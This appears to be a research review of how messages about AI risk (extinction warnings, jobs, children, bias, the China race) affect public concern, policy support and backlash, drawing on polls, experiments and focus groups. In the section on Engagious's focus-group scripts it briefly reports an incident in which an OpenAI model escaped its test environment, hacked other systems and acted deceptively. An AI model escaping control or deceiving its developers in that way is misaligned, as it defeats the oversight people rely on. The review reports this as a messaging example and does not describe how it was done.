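The forum post argues that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight. That would explain why the environmental message succeeded, since people can oppose a particular data center at its planning hearing. The post also notes that the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people in London, while a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. This comparison is weaker evidence than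 the trial, because attending a protest takes far more time than signing a petition and because the residents had a single project to stop.

### What warnings of catastrophe do

Some critics think warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three preregistered experiments at the University of Zurich. Between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people online, mostly American and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing.

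Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7% of the scale's range. Participants still considered immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, more likely than existential ones.

The best evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would look significant by chance even if none were true, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the drop fell just short of statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a small change in the other direction, which could also be due to chance. Reading about extinction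 therefore seems unlikely to make people much less concerned about present harms, at least right afterward.

The result resembles findings from the pandemic, when attention to climate change fell but worry about it mostly did not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as humanlike, points out that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' funding, expertise and regulatory attention. For example, a Senate committee with time for only one hearing on AI still has to choose which subject to cover.

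Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition and, in the second experiment, for AI policies. Their article reports only the effects on perceived risk, though, so it shows that headlines about extinction raise concern but not whether they raise support for rules.

A study of 1,200 Americans compared messages that presented the existential risk from AI in a fearful tone, a hopeful tone or a mixture of the two. All three raised support for regulation compared with a control group. The hopeful message raised it most, partly by making people think that regulation would work. The fearful message raised people's sense of danger most, and fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. So a message about extinction can increase support for rules, and it may do so better if it also gives people a reason to think the rules would help. In a pilot with 100 participants,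 *Effective AI Outreach* likewise found that short explanations of AI risk raised both concern and support for regulation, but the sample was too small to show by how much.

A long discussion might move people more than a few headlines. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, one of its two authors, spoke for 13 minutes, answered a moderator's questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's survey answers from before and after the event.

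The 89 participants' mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose by about six points, and 54 of them gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that overstates the change, because participants chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range into the next. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

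This is much weaker evidence than an experiment. There was no control group, Soares is a coauthor of the paper, and some people may have felt expected to sound more worried after the talk. The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterward. The survey measured concern and priorities but did not cover support for any particular law. The result for newcomers is the most interesting because most of the public has heard little of the argument, but newcomers who attend a lecture on extinction are probably more open to it than most people.

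These findings are compatible with the two tests of willingness to act, because a person can become more worried about extinction and still feel more inclined to sign a petition about jobs.

### From present harms to catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to begin with everyday harms even if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. They argue that a law passed because of suicides linked to chatbots could require companies to test AI systems before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability for harm. The same requirements would help with more dangerous systems. They admit that such campaigns could produce only parental controls and content warnings. No experiment has tested whether people who support a law to protect children go on to support one against catastrophic risk.

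A campaign can also try to make the connection within a single message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of sessions, in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. These were small focus groups with no control group, and Engagious doesn't name a sponsor or say how many people took part.

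The script it recommends begins with present problems, such as lost jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then describes an emerging problem, an AI system that has already escaped its developer's control. After that it covers future dangers, including people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain power over others, and AI that threatens humans on its own. It ends with six measures the government could take.

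The July script cited three leaders of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. This is known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says future dangers no longer seemed implausible.

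The incident may well explain the difference, since it gave people the concrete example that messages about extinction usually lack. But Engagious changed other parts of the script too. The August version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the much higher-scoring claim that it is dehumanizing. To isolate the effect of the incident, researchers would have to randomly assign people to scripts with the incident, the leaders' warnings, both or neither.

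The order of the script hasn't been properly tested either. Engagious expected from the start that discussing present harms would build the credibility needed to bring up catastrophic ones, and it reports no version that put the catastrophe first. Such a version might have worked just as well.

In July, participants supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk, so an advocate who only wants people to approve of those measures may not need to mention catastrophe. Mentioning it could still matter later, because someone who supports an emergency off switch but doesn't expect an emergency has little reason to complain if Congress drops the switch from the bill.

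Engagious also tested a script in favor of rapid AI development that promised great gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants disbelieved many of its claims. Real opponents may choose better arguments, and they are likely to argue that strict rules would help China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that in April a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when the question raised that possibility. But their answers to one question don't show whether they would keep that opinion through months of advertising.

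Some of the conservative men in the focus groups worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. That is surprising, because most Republicans in the Fox News poll preferred that the United States act independently. A few men in focus groups are much weaker evidence than a national poll, but some Republicans may object less to international rules if China has to follow them too.

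### Specific measures or "more regulation"

The conservatives in both rounds were more willing to accept particular measures than "more regulation" as an idea, because they distrusted bureaucracy. They heard these six proposals:

- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies report worrying incidents.
- Companies keep a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The government tightens export controls on AI chips.
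- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centers.

Liberals also liked the specific measures, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government would enforce them competently. Advocates may need to explain to liberals who would check compliance, but the same explanation could put off conservatives if it involves a new agency.

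In two polls, Republicans were more likely to support a specific AI safety rule than more regulation in general. *The AI Safety Majority*, an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. When Navigator Research asked about more regulation in general in October 2026, 61% of Republicans supported it, and the gap between the parties was 13 points, compared with 5 for the off switch.

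The comparison probably overstates the advantage of being specific. The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group, and it asked people to agree or disagree with statements, a format that inflates support. It also found that 82% thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show it was controllable. That is only four points lower than support for an off switch, a far less drastic demand. Many respondents may have been expressing a general wish for human control without considering what each measure would involve.

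Naming a specific measure gives opponents something to attack, as the conflicting polls on California's SB 1047 showed. An off switch polls well partly because the question is asked without any mention of downsides.

A conjoint experiment would better test whether the word "regulation" itself puts Republicans off. In this method, people choose between proposals that differ in several features at once, and researchers assign the features at random so they can estimate the effect of each. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this method to vary a proposal's purpose (safety or innovation), who wrote it (government or technology firms) and its level (national or international). Researchers could also vary whether they describe the same proposal as "more regulation" or by what it requires companies to do. The sample would need enough Republicans to measure the effect on them.

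### Explaining AI as something people control

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, advises advocates to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, to explain that people are involved at every stage, and to show how biased data harms disadvantaged communities. Its report *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) bases this advice on three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, along with interviews and focus groups.

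In the surveys, people answered questions after reading a short message for at least 30 seconds, while a control group read nothing. People who read that AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people agreed 6.5% more than the control group that biased generative AI causes harm. This is a relative change, so if the control group averaged 60 on the 100-point scale, agreement rose by about four points. A message that said AI echoes society's biases, but didn't mention power, had a much smaller effect. Agreement that AI doesn't need humans fell by about 4 to 6% when a message explained their role.

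These effects are modest, and some may be due to chance. FrameWorks Institute tested 32 messages with five sets of questions. If none of the messages had any effect, about eight of the 160 possible comparisons would still pass the institute's test for statistical significance. The report came out in May 2026, but the surveys ended in March 2023, before Pew Research Center recorded the jump in concern about AI. People who have since used chatbots or read about escaped AI systems might respond differently.

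The surveys also asked about policies such as independent audits and a new federal department for AI, but the report doesn't give the messages' effect on support for any of them. It therefore shows that the messages changed how people understood AI, not that they raised support for rules.

In focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI could one day take over seemed reassured when told that it is not conscious, and they began to think of it as a technology humans can control. The FrameWorks Institute considers this an advantage because it lets people concentrate on harms such as biased policing. But it is a serious drawback for advocates worried about catastrophic risk, because a system does not need to be conscious to escape its developers' control or help someone make a weapon.

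Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The FrameWorks Institute's focus groups suggest that some messages about present harms do reduce concern about catastrophe. The focus groups had only 36 participants and the two rounds of interviews had 100, so this effect still needs to be tested in an experiment. Campaigns covering both kinds of risk could avoid the problem by talking about biased or harmful systems without making claims about consciousness.

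Republicans and people who lean Republican made up about 40% of the survey samples, but the report gives no results by party. Most of the later messages named "Black, Brown, and low-income communities" as the people most affected. Advocates who need Republican votes should probably test this wording on Republicans before using it, because arguments about racial discrimination met resistance in Idaho's legislature.

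### Messages for legislators

Politicians and the public may respond to different messages. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran a field experiment in which more than 7,000 state legislators received emails about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others gave expert information. Legislators engaged with the stories about as much as with the expert information, even though AI is a technical subject. But the experiment measured engagement by actions such as clicking on a link, which don't show how a legislator would vote.

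Warnings of extinction may also work better in private meetings than in mass campaigns. According to the forum post, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used them to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Most of the message tests measured something less demanding than public backing. But nobody tried a different argument on a comparable group of parliamentarians, so the meetings themselves may explain some of the support.

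### Effects by type of message

Only one row of the table has an effect on policy support measured against a control group. Empty cells mean no result is available, and "action" includes what people said they would do.

| Message | Concern | Policy support | Action | Party difference | Measured again later? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs | | | Highest theme for Trippenbach and colleagues; 58 out of 100 in the British trial | | |
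| Children | | | Among the two best themes for Trippenbach and colleagues | | No |
| Environment | | | 100 out of 100 in the British trial | | |
| Weapons of mass destruction | | | Middle of the American ranking | Appeals mainly to Trump voters | No |
| Extinction | Raised perceived risk for Hoes and Gilardi | Raised in the study of 1,200 Americans | Lowest theme in the American ranking; 14 out of 100 in the British trial | | Not by Hoes and Gilardi |
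| Present harms, then a real incident, then catastrophe | Seemed to rise in focus groups run by Engagious | Participants favored six specific measures | | Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" | No |
| Bias and social power | Raised awareness of harm from bias for FrameWorks Institute | | | | No |
| AI is not conscious | Seemed to reduce fear of a takeover in focus groups | | | | No |

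## Which messages and messengers provoke backlash

Warnings about AI rarely push people toward the opposite view, judging by experiments on other subjects and a few on AI itself. Organized opposition is probably the more serious danger, but researchers have measured it far less. People call both "backlash," but either can happen without the other. For example, a campaign could persuade most voters and still provoke an industry into spending $100 million to defeat its bill.

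### The backfire effect

Much of the fear that a message will strengthen the belief it attacks comes from a single article. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave students mock news stories in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some versions also contained a correction. The students then rated their agreement with the claim on a five-point scale. Nyhan and Reifler suspected that people who dislike a correction argue against it in their heads and may end up with more reasons for their old belief than they had before.

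They modeled a student's agreement with the false claim as

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*C* + β₂*I* + β₃(*C* × *I*) + β₄*K*

where *C* is 1 for students who read the correction and 0 for the others, *I* is ideology and *K* is political knowledge. The correction changes a student's agreement by β₁ + β₃*I*. Suppose that ideology runs from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative), β₁ is −0.3 and β₃ is 0.2 (all invented). The correction then lowers agreement by 0.9 points among the most liberal students and by 0.3 in the center, but raises it by 0.3 among the most conservative. That increase is a backfire effect. If the result for conservatives were zero, they would only have resisted the correction.

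In the best-known result, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did. But backfire appeared in only two of the five experiments, by Nyhan's later count, and all the participants were undergraduates at one university.

Wood and Porter then looked for the backfire effect on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people (*The Elusive Backfire Effect*, 2016). They chose polarized issues, where backfire should be most likely, and didn't find it on any of them. In another study with Nyhan and Reifler, they found that correcting a claim by Donald Trump about crime made his supporters' beliefs more accurate too. Nyhan later called backfire effects "extremely rare in practice" (*Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, 2021).

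He gave other reasons why false beliefs last. Corrections wear off, they seldom reach the people who need them, and politicians keep repeating the false claim. When President Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, the share of Americans who accepted that he was born in the United States rose, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level. People can also accept a fact and interpret it to suit their side. For example, a voter who learns that an AI system escaped its developer's control may believe the report but blame one careless company and not want a new law.

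These studies corrected facts, whereas most warnings about AI argue for a view of the future, so climate messages are a closer comparison. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six moved several attitudes by one to four percentage points, with little difference between the parties, though none raised donations. *Reply to Loh and Ren* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) found no significant backfire from two leading interventions at any level of ideology or belief in climate change. If anything, conservatives responded slightly more than liberals. Studies could still miss a small backfire in one group, because comparing groups takes very large samples, but they should have found a large one by now.

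### An experiment on AI and jobs

People may agree with a message and still become less willing to do anything about it. Battiston and colleagues found some evidence of this in a preregistered experiment in October and early November 2024, with 3,979 people in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. They randomly assigned each person to read nothing or one of three short statements by an invented politician:

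- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs from automation and AI, and promised policies to promote them.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised policies to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain, combined both predictions and promised both kinds of policy.

Readers couldn't continue until they correctly answered questions about the statement. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave reasons, and chose among nine policies. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition.

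The table gives each statement's effect in percentage points, compared with reading nothing:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant effect |

The optimistic and pessimistic statements both moved opinion in the intended direction, whereas a backfire effect would have moved it the opposite way. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic.

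Support also shifted away from the more extreme petitions. The optimistic statement lowered willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points, and the balanced statement lowered willingness to sign the optimistic one by 3.4. Among people willing to sign something, the balanced petition gained 3.9 points after the optimistic statement and 6.1 after the balanced statement. Battiston and colleagues call this a reduction in polarization, referring to the choice between petitions rather than the distance between parties. They also found no significant difference in the effects by political ideology.

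They conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements but not for the pessimistic one, which is closest to what a safety advocate would say. The pessimistic statement increased support for intervention but had no measurable effect on willingness to sign. With groups of about 3,000, the study could easily have missed a true effect of two points in either direction.

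The balanced statement persuaded people that politicians should act, but it left fewer people willing to sign. The overall drop in willingness came from people who had no clear opinion about AI and jobs beforehand, and a new campaign needs those people. Advocates who concede AI's benefits may therefore collect fewer signatures, at least in the short run, even if more people agree with them.

Stated willingness also overstates how many people act. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the website. The researchers couldn't match those signatures to the statements people had read, so they don't know whether any statement changed the number of real signatures.

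A follow-up survey of 2,991 of the participants about two months later found no remaining effect on policy preferences. But with roughly 750 people per group, it would probably miss a difference smaller than about seven points, which is as large as the biggest original effect on demand for intervention. Trump's election and the fall of the German government had also given people other things to think about.

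The experiment provides little direct evidence about safety policy. Its statements and petitions concerned jobs, not testing rules or catastrophic risk, and people may feel less torn about preventing a catastrophe than about a technology that could both create and destroy jobs. The politician was also invented, and so couldn't give a party cue. "Politicizing AI" in this experiment meant reading one politician's view, which is very different from a fight between Democrats and Republicans.

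### Disliking the remedy

People may doubt a warning because they dislike the proposed remedy, a tendency called solution aversion. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this with climate change and crime. In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees during the century, then evaluated a policy to address the warming. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast when the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. Democrats' answers didn't depend on the policy.

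Liberals also played down a problem when they disliked the solution. Those who favored gun control were more likely to play down violent break-ins if the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

The experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. If about 40 Republicans read each version of the climate text, the true difference could be from 13 to 53 points. The direction of the effect is reasonably certain, but advocates shouldn't expect proposing a free-market remedy to more than double belief in a problem.

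For AI, the remedy many people dislike is a slowdown that might let China take the lead. The Politico poll that Goddard describes suggests that many Americans can dislike this remedy without denying the danger. In September 2026, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. If half of all respondents rejected a slowdown, at least 13% of all respondents rejected it despite seeing the danger, because only 37% did not see the danger.

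That doesn't rule out solution aversion among the rest. Some people may have dismissed the danger because they associated it with a slowdown. A proper test would be to give everyone the same warning, randomly pair it with either a slowdown by American companies alone or a treaty that also binds China, and then ask how likely they think the danger is. If Republicans rated the danger as more likely when the warning came with the treaty, solution aversion would be the likely reason.

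### The race with China

In September, Trump answered calls for a slowdown by telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). Republicans care more about this race than Democrats do. In June, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). The age gap was even wider, at 56% of people over 64 and 26% of those under 30.

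The parties also differ on a slowdown. A CBS News/YouGov poll in mid-September found that 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans wanted American companies to slow or stop AI development. This 27-point gap is wider than most of the gaps on regulation. Among all adults, 55% supported slowing or stopping in the CBS poll. A week later, 77% did in a Quinnipiac University poll, which specified that companies would slow or stop "until their safety can be evaluated." Giving a reason and an end point seems to make a slowdown more acceptable, though news in the week between the polls may also have affected the results.

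Neither question mentioned China. When Swartz asked voters to choose between stricter rules and the lead over China, even Republicans were more likely to favor the rules than to oppose them. An earlier survey, in March 2025, had a similar result. Most voters in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, so choosing the rules doesn't mean they are indifferent to the race. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that slightly fewer than half of adults gave high priority to competing with China, while far more gave high priority to keeping AI under human control.

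The argument for racing ahead also isn't very persuasive on its own. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters unattributed quotations from well-known people. One was from David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, who had said that the country must "do everything we can to help our companies win" and remove red tape. Of the voters who read it, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. By comparison, 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, that AI works against "the working man."

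Fear of falling behind can still help the industry when it is tied to a particular bill. In its late 2025 poll, TechNet (2025) told voters that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills and asked whether such a "fragmented system" would make it harder to beat China. Two-thirds were very or somewhat concerned. The question was leading, but the industry's advertisements will frame the issue in a similar way.

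Advocates can use national security too. In a poll by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), 85% of Republican voters favored independent audits to check that advanced AI systems are secure and pose no major national security risks. That is far more than the share of Republicans who want "more regulation," although the question gave a reason for audits and none against them. A security frame might also help people believe the warning, if solution aversion works for AI as it does for climate change. But it also reminds people of the rival they fear, which could make them less willing to slow down. None of these polls randomly assigned people to hear the China argument, so they can't show how much it reduces support.

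### Company leaders who warn about their own products

Critics say that executives who warn of extinction are really advertising. They argue that the warnings make the product sound very powerful, and that a company that asks for rules gets to help write them. Much of the public is inclined to distrust the companies' motives. CBS News (2026) found in May that 78% of Americans thought AI companies were promoting AI to give themselves more power. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30.

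An AI company's warning about AI may promote its products, but it can also frighten customers and invite regulation. People who disbelieve a company's promises may still believe an admission that makes it look bad. Many of the warnings come from academics with nothing to sell, so the case that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on whether company executives are sincere.

Polls on trust measure opinions of companies' conduct, so they can't show how people react to executives' warnings. The conservatives in Engagious's focus groups found such warnings unconvincing, but the script also changed in other ways when the executives were removed, which makes it impossible to isolate the executives' effect. Toscano and Stone removed the names from their quotations, so their results apply only to the messages. Of their respondents, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that builders of AI must "cultivate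 moral discernment," but that is hard to disagree with, whoever says it. A useful experiment would attribute one warning at random to an executive, a scientist, a general or a pastor. Distrust of AI companies is well measured, but until someone runs that experiment, the idea that it makes their warnings less convincing is only a reasonable guess.

### The charge that safety rules protect large firms

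Critics suspect that large AI companies welcome regulation because it will drive out their smaller competitors. A $2 million safety audit, for example, would cost a company with $10 billion in sales 0.02% of its revenue, but would cost a start-up with $10 million in sales 20%. This accusation appeals to people who distrust big business, including many who would otherwise support safety rules.

Lawmakers can solve this problem, at least partly, by how they draft the law. They can apply it only to companies that spend a great deal on training a model, since those companies build the most powerful systems, and exempt start-ups. Large firms also don't act as if every safety rule benefits them. OpenAI's president, for example, helped fund a political committee that opposes strict state rules. A critic could answer, consistent with this evidence, that a company may fight strict state laws because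 it wants a weak federal one.

TechNet, an industry association, has tested the start-up argument on voters, but in relation to conflicting state laws rather than safety rules. In response to an agree-or-disagree question in its poll, 69% agreed that a single national standard was important so that start-ups could compete with bigger AI companies. The result shows that concern for start-ups is easy to evoke, but not that the argument would reduce support for a safety law, particularly one that exempts start-ups.

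### The "doomer" label

Opponents of AI safety rules often call people who warn of extinction "doomers," which suggests a gloomy temperament rather than an argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) compared the arguments of optimists and pessimists, using AI models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Two people checked a sample covering thirty speakers. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects countermeasures to appear as AI improves gradually. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control of a system that modifies itself, and that there would be no second chance.

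This is a fair reply to the label, since evidence can change a forecast but not a temperament. But guests on one podcast are unlikely to be typical of everyone who argues about AI, and the researchers didn't judge whether the arguments were sound.

It is unknown whether the "doomer" label works on the public. It may be less effective now that so many people share some of the worry. In September 2026, 73% of adults said they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But people who tell a pollster this may still not want to be associated with doomers. The label could also become a party cue, from which Republicans learn that people on their side don't talk that way. Trump has begun to send that cue, and he also told reporters that "negative forces" were behind the calls for a slowdown.

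### Predictions that fail

If an advocate predicts that AI will cause a disaster by a certain year and none happens, critics can argue that the next warning deserves no more attention than the last. *AI 2027* runs this risk because its title names a year. If 2027 passes without a disaster, many people will remember the title better than any qualification inside.

The reply is that a quiet year is weak evidence against a modest probability of disaster. If an expert correctly gives a 10% chance of a disaster within five years, there is a 90% chance that nothing happens and the expert looks foolish. People may also heed the warning and prevent the disaster. Both points are sound but rather unsatisfying, because a forecaster who was simply wrong could make them too.

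Advocates can reduce the risk of losing trust over failed predictions by making smaller predictions that people can check sooner, such as whether AI systems will pass a given hacking test within a year, and by admitting when they were wrong. There is no comparable evidence on how much trust advocates lose when a prediction about AI fails. They could plausibly lose trust this way, but also by understating a risk that then arrives early.

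### Disruptive protest and violence

Experiments on other movements have measured this risk much better. In 2020 Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments in which people learned about either moderate protests or extreme ones, which included blocking highways and vandalizing property. People supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its cause less. This happened with causes on the left and the right and depended little on people's earlier views.

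A radical group can still help its moderate allies, which is called a positive *radical flank effect*. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested for this effect in two experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, published in 2022. A moderate group won more support when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, because the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

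Something similar may have happened in Britain in November 2022, when the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organization. The survey had no control group, so it can't show that the protests caused this.

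These findings are consistent if the public can tell the groups apart, so that the radicals lose support and the moderates gain some by contrast. Friends of the Earth is well known in Britain, but probably few people could name any organization that works on AI safety. If someone set fire to a data center over extinction risk, many might blame everyone who had warned about extinction. An attack on a person would be worse, and it would give opponents a strong argument that the warnings are dangerous. These predictions are conjecture, because experiments in which people read a short description can't reproduce weeks of news about a real attack.

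AI protests have so far offered little to study. Demonstrators gathered outside an OpenAI conference in San Francisco on September 29, 2026, and national polls on the speed of AI were published before and after the protest. But the polls asked different questions, so comparing them wouldn't show whether the protest affected public opinion.

### Opposition that changes few minds

Organized opponents can defeat a popular measure without turning most people against it. Nyhan cites a proposal in President Obama's health care bill under which Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, would cover voluntary talks with doctors about end-of-life care. The idea had support in both parties until Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, claimed that it would create "death panels." Congress dropped it, and patients did not get the coverage until 2015. A rule requiring government approval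 of AI systems would be as easy to caricature.

Rich opponents of AI rules are already spending money to fight them, but not simply in reaction to warnings. Investors who expect to profit from AI would resist expensive rules however politely advocates asked for them. To show that a campaign provoked opposition, researchers would need to compare similar states or bills with and without the campaign. Using AI regulation as an election issue might turn that opposition partisan. The *Washington Post*, which Hendrix cites, reported that Democrats had "seized on" Trump's resistance to regulation as a line of attack in the midterms. Democrats may have won votes this way, but they also signaled to Republicans that regulating AI was a Democratic cause.

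Republican politicians seem to have less to fear from their own voters. Toscano and Stone randomly varied a congressional candidate's party and position on AI and asked people whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters favored Republican candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children, and Harris voters favored Democrats who would. Toscano and Stone advise taking these answers "with a grain of salt," since people are poor at predicting their votes. They work for a think tank that has campaigned against efforts to block state AI laws.

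Advocates have least reason to fear the best-measured risk, that a warning will push individuals the other way. The loss of support from disruptive protest is well established for other movements, while the evidence that a balanced statement makes people less willing to sign a petition comes from one large experiment about jobs. There are polls and sensible arguments about company leaders, the doomer label, failed predictions and the charge of protecting large firms, but no measured effect of any of these on support for safety rules. The same is true of countermobilization, which could matter more than all of them.

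## What keeps policy in place after attention falls

Public attention to a problem may peak for only a few months, but a resulting law can stay in force for decades. Peters and Hogwood's counts suggest this kind of lasting effect, since the US government stayed more active in several policy areas after its peak decade than it had been before. Other peaks in attention have left very little lasting policy. Whether policy lasts depends partly on what advocates have ready when attention rises, and partly on whether they get a law or only a promise.

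### Policy windows

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon explained why a proposal can wait for years and then pass in weeks. He thought three things develop more or less separately. Officials recognize a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood changes, for instance after an election. A *policy window* opens when all three come together. Most windows close before anyone can use them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016). Attention often moves to another problem before officials could design a policy from scratch, so someone must have designed it in advance.

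California had a proposal ready because Governor Gavin Newsom, after vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, had asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. They recommended letting companies design their own safety practices while the state checked their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, follows that approach.

By December 2026 members of Congress had also proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Congress had no bills this strong when concern jumped in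 2023.

Political will is currently the weakest of Kingdon's three conditions. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump can veto what they pass. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take effect only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues object that AI develops too fast for such a delay. By then the public may also have lost interest, while the companies will still be lobbying.

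Kingdon's theory is better at explaining old laws than at predicting new ones. Whether or not one of these bills passes in 2027, people will explain the result by saying whether the policy window was open.

### Why demand falls after a law passes

A successful law can make the public look less interested in regulation. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a thermostat, which stops calling for heat once the room is warm enough. His model is

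*R* = *P*∗ − *P*

where *P*∗ is the level of policy people prefer, *P* is the current level and *R* is their demand for more. Pollsters who ask whether the government does "too much" or "too little" are measuring *R*, so the answers can change even if *P*∗ doesn't.

Suppose we rate the strictness of AI rules from 0 to 10, and the current rules are at 2. Of 1,000 adults, 100 want a level of 2, 250 want 4, 350 want 6 and 300 want 8. Congress then passes a law that raises the level to 4. The last row shows what would happen if the law also provoked a backlash, so that everyone wanted a level two points lower than before:

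| | Too little regulation | About right | Too much | Would keep the law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the law | 90% | 10% | 0% | |
| After the law, same preferences | 65% | 25% | 10% | 90% |
| After the law, with a backlash | 30% | 35% | 35% | 65% |

In the second row, demand for more regulation has dropped by 25 points, and a tenth of the public now says there is too much. Nobody has changed their mind, and nine people in ten would rather keep the law than return to the old rules, but opponents would call this a backlash. Demand for more regulation can fall whether or not people have changed their minds, so pollsters who want to detect a backlash should also ask whether to keep the law or repeal it.

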